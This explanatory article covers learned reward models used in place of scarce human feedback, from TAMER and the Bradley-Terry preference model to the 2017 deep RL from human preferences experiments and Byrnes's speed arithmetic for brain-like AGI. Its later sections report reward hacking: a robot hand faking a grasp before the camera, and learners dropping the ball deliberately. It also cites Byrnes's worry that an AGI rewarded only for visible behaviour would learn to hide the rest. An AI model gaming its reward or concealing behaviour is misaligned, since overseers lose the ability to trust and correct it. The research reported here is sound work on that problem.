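# Learned models of human caregivers as stand-ins for scarce human feedback

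## Why a fast learner outruns the people teaching it

A learned model of a caregiver is a program that predicts how a person, or a group of people, would judge a piece of behaviour. Engineers build one when they want human judgment to guide an artificial agent but have too little human time. They collect a limited number of judgments, fit a model to them, and use its predictions to reward the agent until they have new judgments. Chatbot makers already use a version of this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The word "caregiver" comes from a more speculative use, in which some researchers hope to raise a future machine much as parents raise a child. Such a machine may think too fast for any parent to keep up.

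The learner is the agent in training. The caregiver is the person whose reactions should guide it, as a parent's reactions guide a child. The stand-in is the model that provides feedback in the caregiver's place.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, the learner acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that actions followed by high reward become more frequent. Its rule for choosing actions, called a policy, gives each available action a probability in each situation. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over time, regardless of the reasons behind the reward.

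A dog learns to lie on its mat while the family eats because its owner gives it a treat when it lies down and nothing when it begs. The treat is the reward, and the dog's habits around the table are its policy. The dog can't see what the owner means by good manners, so it learns only from the treats.

Now suppose the owner starts working evenings and buys a treat dispenser with a camera. For a week the owner marks video clips as good or bad. The dispenser's software learns to predict those marks, then releases treats based on its own predictions. This kind of software is a reward model. It gives a piece of behaviour a single number, which the learner learns to increase. A check-in happens on Sunday, when the owner marks some new clips and the software updates.

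The principle is old. In the paper that introduced the imitation game, Turing (1950) proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it. He had estimated that programming an adult mind by hand might take sixty people fifty years. In his simplest "child machine", a punishment signal made the events shortly before it unlikely to recur, and a reward signal made the events that led up to it more likely.

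Turing thought rewards and punishments could be at best a part of teaching. He argued that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments applied. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by playing Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no", would be very sore by the end. He therefore wanted "unemotional" channels as well, such as a language in which the teacher could give orders.

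### Raising a brain-like machine

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI with the broad competence of a human mind. In the series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes one possible form of AGI, whose learning and motivation use algorithms similar to those of the human brain. In his account, large parts of the brain, including the cortex, learn nearly everything from experience. Older circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the innate drives, which make pain bad and eating when hungry good. These drives act as a reward function, the rule that determines how much reward each moment brings. Byrnes writes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that the source code of a brain-like AGI has a slot for the reward function, and programmers can put whatever they want in it.

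Nobody has built a brain-like AGI. Unlike a present-day language model, whose developers adjust its weights in training and then leave them fixed while people use it, a brain-like AGI would keep learning for as long as it ran, so its need for guidance would have no obvious end.

If a machine learns roughly as a child does, people might be able to raise it as they raise a child. The idea appeals partly because specifying a machine's knowledge and goals by hand looks so hard. Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) judged that hand-coding the knowledge needed for even child-like intelligence "borders on the impossible". *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no closed formula for reward could capture human interests, so it would be better to build an AGI that resembles the brain throughout and rear it in a caring environment.

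Other versions of the idea draw on different parts of childhood. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) applies it to language models and proposes presenting the training text as first-person experience, in a chosen order, with values included from the start. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) focuses on the later years and recommends that people loosen their control in careful steps as the system develops.

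A loving home is not enough on its own. Byrnes points to people who have lovingly raised wolves or chimpanzees from birth, sometimes with gruesome results. Human children are born with drives that make a parent's smile rewarding, but a machine has such drives only if someone builds them in.

Jilk, Herd and colleagues (2017) took this difficulty seriously in *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*. They use "neuromorphic" for systems that imitate the essential computations of human cognition. They argued that reasoning by analogy with people is appropriate and even necessary for such systems, although it is a mistake for most kinds of AI. In their view, drives that promote social interaction may be essential for intelligence to develop, and may also give designers a target if they want a machine friendly to people. Researchers would therefore work out the human social drives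 and install them before raising the machine in a human family.

Byrnes broadly agrees about that order. His formula, which he calls somewhat oversimplified, is that the right innate social instincts plus the right life experience produce an AGI with pro-social goals. He thinks growing up in a loving family would probably work as the life experience, but he is less sure that it is necessary, the best choice, or practical.

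He also doubts that a good upbringing would last. Grown children move to a distant city and drop the habits that do not suit them, and a machine that never stops learning could do the same. However, an AGI might take irreversible actions, or edit itself to make its early desires permanent, before later experience weakened them. Both possibilities make it important that guidance arrives in time, which is difficult in practice.

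### The arithmetic of speed

Byrnes considers the most literal version of human guidance, in which a person does the job of the brain's innate reward circuits and assigns a reward to each of the machine's thoughts. He supposes that a brain-like AGI running at human speed might have 10 "thoughts" a second, and he expects such systems to run at 10 to 100 times human speed.

These figures are conjecture about a system that does not exist, and Byrnes offers the 10 as a placeholder. He uses "thought" to mean a passing pattern of activity in the machine's model of the world, which may be nothing like a sentence. If the learner runs at *s* times human speed and a person takes *t* seconds to make a judgment, 10 × *s* × *t* thoughts go by in that time. A sensible value for *t* is 4 seconds. In the first deep-learning experiments of 2017, people took about that long to make a comparison, which meant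 saying which of two short clips was better.

| Speed relative to a human | Thoughts per second | Thoughts during one 4-second comparison | Equivalent stretch of human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 10 | 40 | 4 seconds |
| 10× | 100 | 400 | 40 seconds |
| 50× | 500 | 2,000 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 100× | 1,000 | 4,000 | 6 minutes 40 seconds |

At 50 times human speed, the learner has about 2,000 thoughts in the time a person takes to make one decision. If that person leaves at six in the evening and returns at nine the next morning, the learner has gone the equivalent of a month without supervision.

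The figure of 2,000 overstates the problem because no parent reacts to every thought a child has. The table shows that 40 thoughts pass without a reaction even at human speed. A fairer test is whether the learner could get reactions as often as a child does, measured on its own clock. If a parent responds to a child once every 3 minutes and 20 seconds, the caregiver of a learner running 50 times as fast would have to deliver a judgment every 4 seconds without a break. One person could do that for a while but not all day, and a team working in shifts would still have only 4 seconds to think about each judgment.

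Delay is a separate difficulty because Turing's reward signal acts on the events that led up to it. When a reaction arrives 2,000 thoughts after the event that prompted it, the learner has many more thoughts to sort through before it can connect the two.

Byrnes also expects millions of copies of the learner soon after the first. Keeping one caregiver on duty for each of a million copies, at every hour of the week, would require more than four million people working forty hours a week. If the copies thought at 50 times human speed and a person spent 4 seconds judging each thought, two billion people would have to be working at any given moment.

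Turing noted that machine parts analogous to nerve cells already ran about a thousand times faster than the cells themselves, and he counted this as a "margin of safety" that could absorb losses of speed elsewhere. He also assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child. These remarks are in tension, because if the pupil becomes a thousand times faster and the teacher does not, the same amount of teaching takes up nearly all the time needed to educate the machine.

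Even with more time, a person would struggle to grade the learner's thoughts, because they are activity inside a vast learned model full of concepts the machine invented for itself. Byrnes compares this to judging how the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is doing from a record of the connections in his brain. In practice, people can judge what the learner does and says, and stand-ins learn from such judgments.

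### Four responses

The simplest remedy is to slow the learner down until people can keep up, but this puts the developer at a competitive disadvantage. In a more aggressive estimate, Byrnes supposes hardware that could run a brain-like system at 1,000 times human speed, so that one week of computing would hold about twenty years of experience. He allows that the true figure could be much lower or higher. If the upbringing also required 3,000 hours of live conversation, those hours would take about eighteen weeks, even with people talking day and night. Developers would probably need many attempts before one worked. A rival who believed, rightly or wrongly, that the conversation was unnecessary would finish far ahead.

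Developers could add people instead. Byrnes suggests that ten copies of a machine might each talk to a different person for an hour and then merge what they had learned. He guesses that the result would be close to that of ten consecutive hours of conversation. This would take less calendar time but the same total number of human hours. Adding people also wouldn't reduce the delay in feedback, because a reaction that takes 4 seconds to form would still arrive minutes late relative to the learner's speed.

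A third option is to let the machine learn alone from text and video, which it can take in at any speed. Byrnes is more hopeful about this than most. He thinks people in industrialised societies overrate explicit instruction, and cites anthropological work that found people rarely pass on culture through direct teaching. People could also label the videos in advance.

But Byrnes's later *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* shows a limit to this approach. It separates "Sympathy Reward", which comes from thinking that someone you like is feeling pleasure, from "Approval Reward", which comes when that person feels good while thinking about you. Videos could provide the first but not the second, because nobody in a recording is thinking about the machine that watches it. For approval, Byrnes falls back on live conversation, in which the machine solves a problem and a person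 says "great!", so teaching the machine to care what people think of it again depends on slow human feedback.

The remaining option is to train a model to predict human judgments, using as many as people can supply, and let it stand in for them. The model can judge at machine speed for every copy of the learner, so the number of rewards no longer depends on the number of human judgments. If it works, a learner could get something like a caregiver's reaction to everything it does, with real people stepping in only at check-ins. Byrnes has also considered this and expects it to fail, because he thinks rewarding only the behaviour people can see teaches a machine to hide the rest.

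Turing's limit applies whether or not that objection is right. A thousand comparisons, each a choice between two options, carry at most a thousand bits of information about what the caregiver wants. A stand-in can turn them into a billion rewards, but the extra rewards add no information about the caregiver. Anything else in them comes from the model's earlier training or from its guesses about cases nobody judged.

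How much this matters depends on what a caregiver gives a child. If caregivers mostly judge one act after another, a model that predicts those judgements well might be nearly enough. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026), which draws on the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, describes guidance that is harder to predict, in which a good caregiver supports the other person's growing capacity to act for themselves without steering them towards a predetermined result. The paper also rejects the idea that human values are fixed before care begins and only need to be encoded. Such guidance shapes what a child comes to value and understand, as well as which acts the child repeats. A reward model is fitted to something much narrower, a record of which behaviour people preferred. Does a learner trained on its scores receive the caregiver's guidance, or only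 a measurable proxy for it?

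## How human judgments are turned into a reward model

The simplest feedback a person can give a learner is "good" or "bad", entered by pressing a key. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) built a stand-in for the person from this feedback alone. They called their method TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement).

### Predicting a trainer's approval

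In TAMER, a trainer watches the learner on a screen and has one key for approval and one for disapproval. A program builds a model that predicts how strongly the trainer would approve of each available action in each situation, and the learner takes the action with the highest prediction. Whenever the trainer presses a key, the program compares the press with the prediction and corrects the model. If the model had predicted 0.2 for an action and the trainer's approval counts as 1, the error is 0.8, and the prediction rises for that action and similar ones. When the trainer presses nothing, the program leaves the model unchanged, because the trainer may just have looked away or left satisfied.

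People also react late. In Mountain Car, a game in which a car rocks back and forth between two hills until it has the momentum to climb out, the learner acted about every 150 milliseconds, so it had already taken further actions by the time a person pressed a key. Knox and Stone assumed that each press was a response to something 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier and divided the credit evenly over that window. If a press lands just as a step ends, the latest step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

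A TAMER learner chooses the action it expects the trainer to approve of most now, rather than adding up expected future approval as a reinforcement learner adds up reward. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered where an action leads before pressing the key, so the feedback takes the action's consequences into account. This makes learning quick, but the learner depends entirely on the trainer for foresight.

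Nine people trained TAMER learners to play Tetris, and by the third game the learners were clearing about 66 lines a game. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, and the learners kept playing using only their learned model of the trainer's feedback. Other programs searched for good policies without a trainer and eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games.

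Earlier systems used the trainer's signal directly as reward. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, for instance, added it to the reward from a virtual kitchen. Such a system has no model of the trainer, so the human part of its reward stops when the trainer leaves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed to two other methods in which the agent learned only during episodes when a trainer was giving feedback. They judged this infeasible for video games that take thousands of hours of play to learn well.

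TAMER only partly solves that problem. Once the trainer leaves, neither the model nor the learner's behaviour changes. To keep improving without the trainer, a learner needs a separate policy that can change with practice and a reward model to score that practice. Christiano and colleagues built such a system and also changed the question people had to answer.

### From one choice to a reward

Christiano and colleagues asked people to pick the better of two clips, each one to two seconds long. People could also call the clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or decline to compare them, and the program then discarded the pair. The researchers had found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

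The reward model is a neural network that takes in what the learner observed and did at one moment and returns a number. Nobody supplies the right numbers, so training has to find numbers that would explain the choices people made.

Suppose the dog owner with the treat dispenser now compares clips instead of marking them one by one. The reward model scores three moments of clip 1 at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, for a total of 1.5, and three moments of clip 2 at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, for a total of 0.5. The next step is to turn these totals into a prediction of which clip the owner will choose.

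One way is to give each clip a weight and suppose that people choose in proportion to the weights, so that a clip with three times the weight of its rival wins three times out of four. A total reward can't serve as the weight because it may be negative, but its exponential is always positive. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the summed rewards of the two clips, then

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

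This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 to rank items from paired comparisons. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(*R*₁) gives 1 / (1 + exp(*R*₂ − *R*₁)), so only the difference between the totals matters. For the two dog clips the difference is 1, and the predicted chance that the owner prefers clip 1 is 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), or 73%. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo scores gives the odds that one beats the other in the same way, and a reward difference of 1 is equivalent to about 174 Elo points.

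Training then compares the prediction with the owner's answer. The penalty, called the cross-entropy loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the owner's choice. If the owner picks clip 1, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the owner picks clip 2, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. A model that always predicted 50% would have a loss of 0.69 every time. The program adjusts the network to lower the total loss over all the comparisons collected so far. This raises the scores of moments in preferred clips and lowers the scores of moments in rejected ones, with larger adjustments for worse predictions.

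When a person chooses between whole clips, the choice doesn't show which moment led to it. If they chose clip 1, in which the dog lay down and yawned, the reward model gives both actions some of the credit. Only clips that show one action without the other can separate their effects.

People also make mistakes, and the formula alone gives a mistake on an easy pair almost zero probability. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which changes a predicted probability *p* to 0.9*p* + 0.05.

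| Reward difference | Chance of choosing the better-scored clip | The same, with 10% random answers | Loss if the person picks the other clip | The same, with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 71% | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 88% | 84% | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 99% | 94% | 5.01 | 2.88 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 95% | 10.00 | 2.99 |

The allowance for mistakes limits the loss from any single mistake to about 3. Without it, one careless click on an obvious pair could add as much loss as thirty correct predictions at 73%, and training could most easily reduce that loss by shrinking the gap between the rewards predicted for good and bad behaviour.

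### Averaging, holding data back and rescaling

A network trained on a few hundred comparisons will have picked up some accidents of those comparisons along with the person's taste. Christiano and colleagues trained three networks, which together make up an ensemble, and averaged their scores. Each network had its own sample of the data, drawn at random with replacement, so some comparisons appeared twice and others not at all. Where the evidence is plentiful the networks should agree. Where it is thin they tend to err in different directions, and averaging cancels part of the error. (The size of their disagreement also helps in choosing which clips to show next.)

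For each network, the researchers held back a fraction 1/*e* of the comparisons (about 37%, or roughly 257 out of 700), which is also the share that a random draw with replacement leaves out on average. The loss on these comparisons shows whether the network has learned something that carries over to new clips or has memorised the old ones. The researchers adjusted a penalty on large network weights until this loss was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A much higher ratio would have suggested memorising, and a ratio near 1 would have suggested that the penalty was too strict for the network to learn all it could.

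They also rescaled the rewards to have an average of zero and a fixed spread. The comparisons don't determine where zero lies. If two clips have equal length, adding 5 to the score of every moment raises both totals by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change and neither does any prediction. Two networks that make the same predictions may therefore put zero in different places, so averaging their rewards only makes sense after rescaling.

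### What the formula assumes about the person

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that all of a person's choices reflect one stable scale. If the owner prefers clip A to clip B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time, the model implies that the owner prefers A to C 88% of the time. No such scale can represent an owner who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so the best fit scores all three clips about equally.

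Teachers may not judge by a fixed standard. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the learner improves, so that the same act earns less approval in the tenth game than in the first. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from them, and sometimes overrode their own judgment to instil a norm. Parents do much the same when they lavishly praise a child's first attempt at tidying up. Some of the recorded feedback is then meant to teach, but the reward model is trained as if all of it reported how good the behaviour was.

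The formula also assumes that people make fewer errors as the difference between clips grows. That seems reasonable except for accidental selections, which the 10% allowance covers. A more doubtful assumption is that people judge a clip by adding up the good and bad within it.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads straight for the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the second clip contains damage, so the summed-reward model ranks the first higher, although most people would presumably prefer the second. A parent likewise judges a toddler running happily towards a road to be worse off than one who has turned back with a grazed knee.

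They propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. Write *V* for the highest total reward still obtainable from a given situation. When actions have predictable results,

regret = *V*(start) − (reward during the clip + *V*(end))

If a learner starts five steps from the goal in a game that deducts 1 point per step, *V*(start) is −5. Two steps towards the goal earn −2 and leave *V*(end) at −3, so the regret is 0. Two steps away also earn −2 but leave *V*(end) at −7, so the regret is 4. The summed-reward model predicts no preference between the two clips. If regret replaces reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, with lower regret preferred, the model predicts a 98% chance that the steps towards the goal are preferred.

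Knox and colleagues tested which account fits real people by teaching volunteers a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid, earning 50 points at its destination and losing 50 if it hits a sheep. Fifty people supplied 1,812 usable judgments. The average loss was 0.69 for a coin toss, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, which correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% assigned to the choice a person made. Regret describes people better, but both formulas left most of the variation unexplained, and some of it may be inconsistency that no formula could predict.

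With about 180 comparisons or more, the regret and summed-reward models both led to near-optimal driving every time. With between 18 and 90, the regret model did so more often. If anything, the comparison favored summed reward, because the researchers had collected a second batch of judgments purely to help that model, and without them it produced a policy worse than random driving. Still, the study used one small game, and the researchers explained its rules in advance and removed people who misunderstood it.

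Under the regret model, the judge must also know what the best available action was. Knox and colleagues grant that this is less plausible when people have less expertise, and a caregiver watching a learner more capable than themselves may have very little. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between the two, in which people consider where a clip is leading but only need to understand what tends to happen under the policy they are watching.

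If people do judge by regret, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that a network fitted with the summed-reward formula learns each action's advantage instead of its reward. The advantage is zero for the best action in a situation and negative for anything worse. With perfect data this mistake is harmless, because a learner that maximises advantage ends up with the same best policies. It also learns faster, because each score already reflects the action's later consequences.

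Estimates are never perfect, though, and small errors can add up. If the best action in some situations scores slightly above zero, the learner may find a loop that raises its total score each time, repeat it forever and never finish the task. If every loop lowers the total, the learner hurries to finish even when it should continue. In 1,080 simulated runs in small grid worlds, treating the advantage as a reward changed performance in 75, and 73 of those fitted this explanation. Knox and colleagues think it simpler to skip the reward training and take the action with the highest advantage at each step, as a TAMER learner does. They interpret chatbot training in the same way. Developers usually collect comparisons of single replies and then train the chatbot as though only its next reply mattered. That is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but it makes sense if the score is an advantage,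 because the person comparing the replies has already taken later effects into account.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's judgments fit the assumed preference model instead of changing the model. They showed some participants the calculated reward or regret of each clip, trained others to judge by one or the other, and changed only the wording of the question for a third group. Displaying the numbers and training people both brought judgments close to the intended model, although in a follow-up study the training failed to carry over to a new task for one of the models. Rewording had weaker effects, which were significant only in some settings. The display is impractical outside an experiment because it requires knowing the reward that the comparisons are meant to reveal. If wording alone can sometimes shift the answers, a stand-in trained on a caregiver's judgments also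 partly learns the influence of the question's wording.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

The missing zero point matters when a learner can decide when a task ends. In the game that deducts 1 point per step, the best policy is to reach the goal quickly. If every step's reward is raised by 2, each step earns a point, and the best policy is to stay away from the goal for as long as possible. Comparisons between clips of equal length are identical in both games. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing early endings from their tasks. They also removed them because the learner could already infer something about falling from an episode that stops when a robot falls over.

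Comparing clips of different lengths could help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that unlimited comparisons would determine the reward of everything that can happen in an environment, under two conditions. People would have to compare every possible stretch of behaviour, including a single step against no step at all, and their errors would have to follow the Bradley-Terry pattern exactly. But it is odd to ask someone whether a single step of behaviour is better than none.

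Under this formula, people's errors show how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose a learner can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble gains half a point on average, so it is worth taking. If the prize were 9, the gamble would lose half a point on average. Someone who judges clips by their outcomes and never makes a mistake will rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so their choices can't show whether the gamble is wise. If the person sometimes errs, and errs less as the gap in value between two outcomes widens, the frequency of errors shows how large each gap is. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends on mistakes having precisely the assumed pattern, and real people's mistakes are unlikely to.

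Under the summed-reward model, single-step comparisons also lack information about how much later rewards should count compared with immediate ones, so the engineer has to choose that weighting.

A person can't judge what a clip doesn't show. The simulated robots in the 2017 experiments normally lose points for applying large turning forces at their joints, but Christiano and colleagues dropped that penalty because people can't see the forces in a video.

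The reward model is least constrained on behaviour that never comes up at all. Skalse and colleagues show that even unlimited comparisons place no constraint on the reward for events that cannot happen in the training environment. If the learner later moves somewhere those events are possible, their scores depend mostly on how the network happens to extrapolate from its training cases. With only a few hundred comparisons, the same is true of many events that could have happened in training but that nobody was shown. The reward model still scores these events, and the scores look like any others. Disagreement within the ensemble may give some warning, but three networks of the same design can also make the same error.

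## What the first deep-learning experiments achieved with little feedback

Christiano and colleagues hid the score from their learners. In the Atari games, they covered the score display with a black rectangle, and in the driving game Enduro they also blanked out the speedometer. The learner got information about its task only from the reward model, which was trained only on comparisons. The researchers kept the true score to measure how much the learner lost by never seeing it.

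Earlier work had already explored learning from preferences, and two of the three peer reviewers of the paper by Christiano and colleagues thought it a small step further. The paper's advance was to scale the idea up from small problems to video games and simulated robots with dozens of moving parts.

### A learner that doesn't wait

Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the learner acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains it on the predicted reward. The second picks pairs of short clips from the learner's behaviour and sends them to a person to compare. The third refits the reward model to the comparisons and passes the updated model to the learner.

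These processes run at the same time, so the learner keeps practising against the latest reward model even when the person takes a break. New comparisons may change the reward for the same behaviour, so the researchers chose learning algorithms that had already worked with shifting rewards in other studies.

At first the learner acts at random, and people compare clips of this random behavior. In the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons came from this stage. In the Atari games, 500 out of 5,500 did, and the researchers trained the reward model on those 500 before the learner started using its scores. Otherwise the learner might have optimized the meaningless scores of an untrained model, settled on a bad policy and never recovered. The Atari reward model also trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so by the end of a run almost half of people's judgments had dropped out of its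 training data. Those judgments were mostly about clips from when the learner played much worse.

Most of the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They received a one- or two-sentence task description and were told to pick the clip in which "better things happen", judging only what they could see. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the first priority was movement to the right, and height broke ties. Contractors who judged Atari clips played the game for five minutes before judging.

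### Five hours of judging for a month of play

An Atari run lasted 50 million steps, which at 15 steps per second of game time is about 930 hours of play, or nearly 39 days. Training took about a day, with sixteen copies of the game running in parallel, so the learner gathered experience roughly 39 times as fast as one person could have watched it. This is not far from the 50-fold speed of the brain-like machine in the earlier example.

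People spent about five hours judging clips. Each comparison covers two 25-step clips, so 5,500 comparisons cover 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the run. This is consistent with the "less than 1%" that Christiano and colleagues give in their paper. The abstract in the conference proceedings gives "about 0.1%", which is too low for the Atari runs with human judges.

The researchers also calculated that a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor cost about $25, while five hours of labour at the US minimum wage cost about $36. They concluded that cutting the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns, since computing already cost almost as much as labour. That conclusion applies to judges who need five minutes of preparation and no expertise. A judge who has to be a doctor, or a child's own parent, costs more and may not be available at all.

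### Seven hundred comparisons for a robot

The researchers tested eight simulated robotics tasks, including balancing a pole, reaching for a target with an arm and making various bodies walk or swim. For each task, they compared a learner trained on 700 human comparisons between clips with one trained on the true reward. They also trained learners on synthetic comparisons, in which a program chose the clip with the higher true reward. These comparisons simulated a caregiver's feedback without fatigue or mistakes.

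With 700 comparisons, the learners performed nearly as well in all eight tasks as learners trained on the true reward, although their progress was less steady. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task.

The evidence is weaker for the human judges than for the program. Each synthetic or true-reward curve in the robotics results is an average of five runs, but each human curve is a single run. Reinforcement learning results can vary widely with the random start, so one good run may be partly luck. On two of the tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, one of the paper's authors gave the feedback because time was short, and an author knows better than a contractor what the algorithm needs. On Hopper, progress was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual schedule.

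With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the learners did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, even though every synthetic comparison came from that same reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the reward model assigns reward to any behaviour that usually precedes high reward, so the learner is encouraged earlier. In the published version, they added that the cause might be a technical side effect, such as the scale of the rewards. One reviewer found the first explanation unsatisfying and asked for a more rigorous analysis. Another suspected that people judge something closer to long-term value than immediate reward, which anticipates the regret model that Knox and colleagues tested five years later. But that could explain only the human results, because the program that made the synthetic comparisons used only the reward within each clip.

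### Mixed results on Atari

The seven Atari games were harder, and people made 5,500 comparisons for each. On most games, human feedback did about as well as the same number of synthetic comparisons or slightly worse, and it often did about as well as synthetic feedback that used 40% fewer comparisons. Christiano and colleagues attributed some of the gap to mistakes and to disagreement between contractors working on the same run. Contractors also worked at an uneven rate, which could concentrate the comparisons on a few kinds of situation. Here too, each human curve shows a single run, while the others average three.

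On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on synthetic feedback matched or came close to the performance of agents trained on the true reward, with only 3,300 comparisons. On Seaquest and Qbert, they came close but learned more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a good deal but never matched the agents trained on the true reward.

Qbert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colours, was the clearest failure with human judges. The learner trained by people never got past the first level. The researchers thought short clips of the game might be confusing and hard to evaluate. In *Learning through human feedback* (2017), Leike, Martic and Legg also counted Breakout as a failure.

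Some of these results reflect the learner more than the stand-in. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, kept nearly the same reward model but paired it with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, the deep Q-network or DQN. Their comparison with the 2017 scores, all from synthetic feedback, includes these results:

| Game | 2017 algorithm, 5,500 comparisons | DQN, 6,800 comparisons |
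|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 |
| Qbert | 13,000 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 |

DQN's 1,300 extra comparisons are unlikely to explain why it scored 1,600 at Enduro while the other learner scored nothing, especially since DQN did worse on Qbert and BeamRider. A learner can perform poorly even when the stand-in supplies a sensible reward.

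### A backflip in under an hour

A game with a known score doesn't need a reward model, so these tests mainly checked that the method worked. It is meant for goals that are hard to write down. Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach the Hopper robot to do backflips, land upright and repeat. They used 800, also made in under an hour, to teach Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, to move forward on one leg. In Enduro, they used about 1,300 to teach a learner to stay level with the other cars. It did so much of the time, but changes in the background disrupted its driving.

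OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the backflip learner gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience while a human judge compared 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips. Those clips contain 45 minutes of footage, about 1% of the learner's experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, but the resulting flip was less elegant than the one learned from feedback.

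The researchers gave all the feedback for these new behaviours themselves. They knew the algorithm and what they wanted, and with no true score to check against, they could judge the result only by watching a video. The backflip shows that an algorithm can learn a hidden goal from 900 yes-or-no answers, at least when an expert gives them. It provides much less evidence about how well an untrained caregiver would do.

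The people judging the clips also have to see clearly what is happening. In another task, a robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth. If people had instead compared more of the original clips, they would have kept rewarding the same trick.

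### When people teach better than the score

The game Enduro awards points for passing cars. A learner that starts by pressing buttons at random almost never passes one, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. The human judges tended to prefer any clip that showed progress towards passing, such as speeding up and closing the gap, even before the learner had overtaken anybody. With this help, the learner beat the same algorithm trained on the true score. Another algorithm, DQN, gets comparable results from the score alone, so the human feedback was partly making up for the first algorithm's weakness at exploring.

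Reward shaping means adding rewards for steps on the way to a goal. Parents do it when they clap for a baby who has pulled herself up on a chair but hasn't yet walked. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human feedback beat synthetic feedback by a clear margin, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The true reward already included a simple hand-written bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful than people's judgment.

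Shaping can also mislead a learner. Ibarz and colleagues found that human feedback beat synthetic feedback in only one of their nine games, BeamRider, and was clearly worse in three. In Pong and Breakout, their judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The resulting reward model sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball on purpose, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of exploration, the judge penalised deaths that the game's score ignores, and the learner became passive. Labelling errors, in 5% to 10% of comparisons, also did harm in that game. The judges all had reasonable ideas of good play, but the learners pursued these partial goals for their own sake, which a child praised for standing up rarely does for long.

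### Endless volleys

Christiano and colleagues then ran an ablation study, removing parts of their system one at a time to see which mattered. They used synthetic comparisons throughout, so human carelessness cannot explain any of the failures.

On the robots, each comparison was much less informative when people saw single frames instead of clips. People also needed a while to work out what was happening in a clip, so very short clips saved them little time. For longer clips, judging time grew roughly in proportion to length, and the researchers chose the shortest clips in that range. They also tried giving the reward model exact scores for each clip instead of comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robots, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that exact scores were hard to predict. On Atari, neither was consistently better.

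One ablation collected all the comparisons at the start. The reward model was trained on them and then stayed fixed while the learner trained against it for the rest of the run. On Pong, the learner sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

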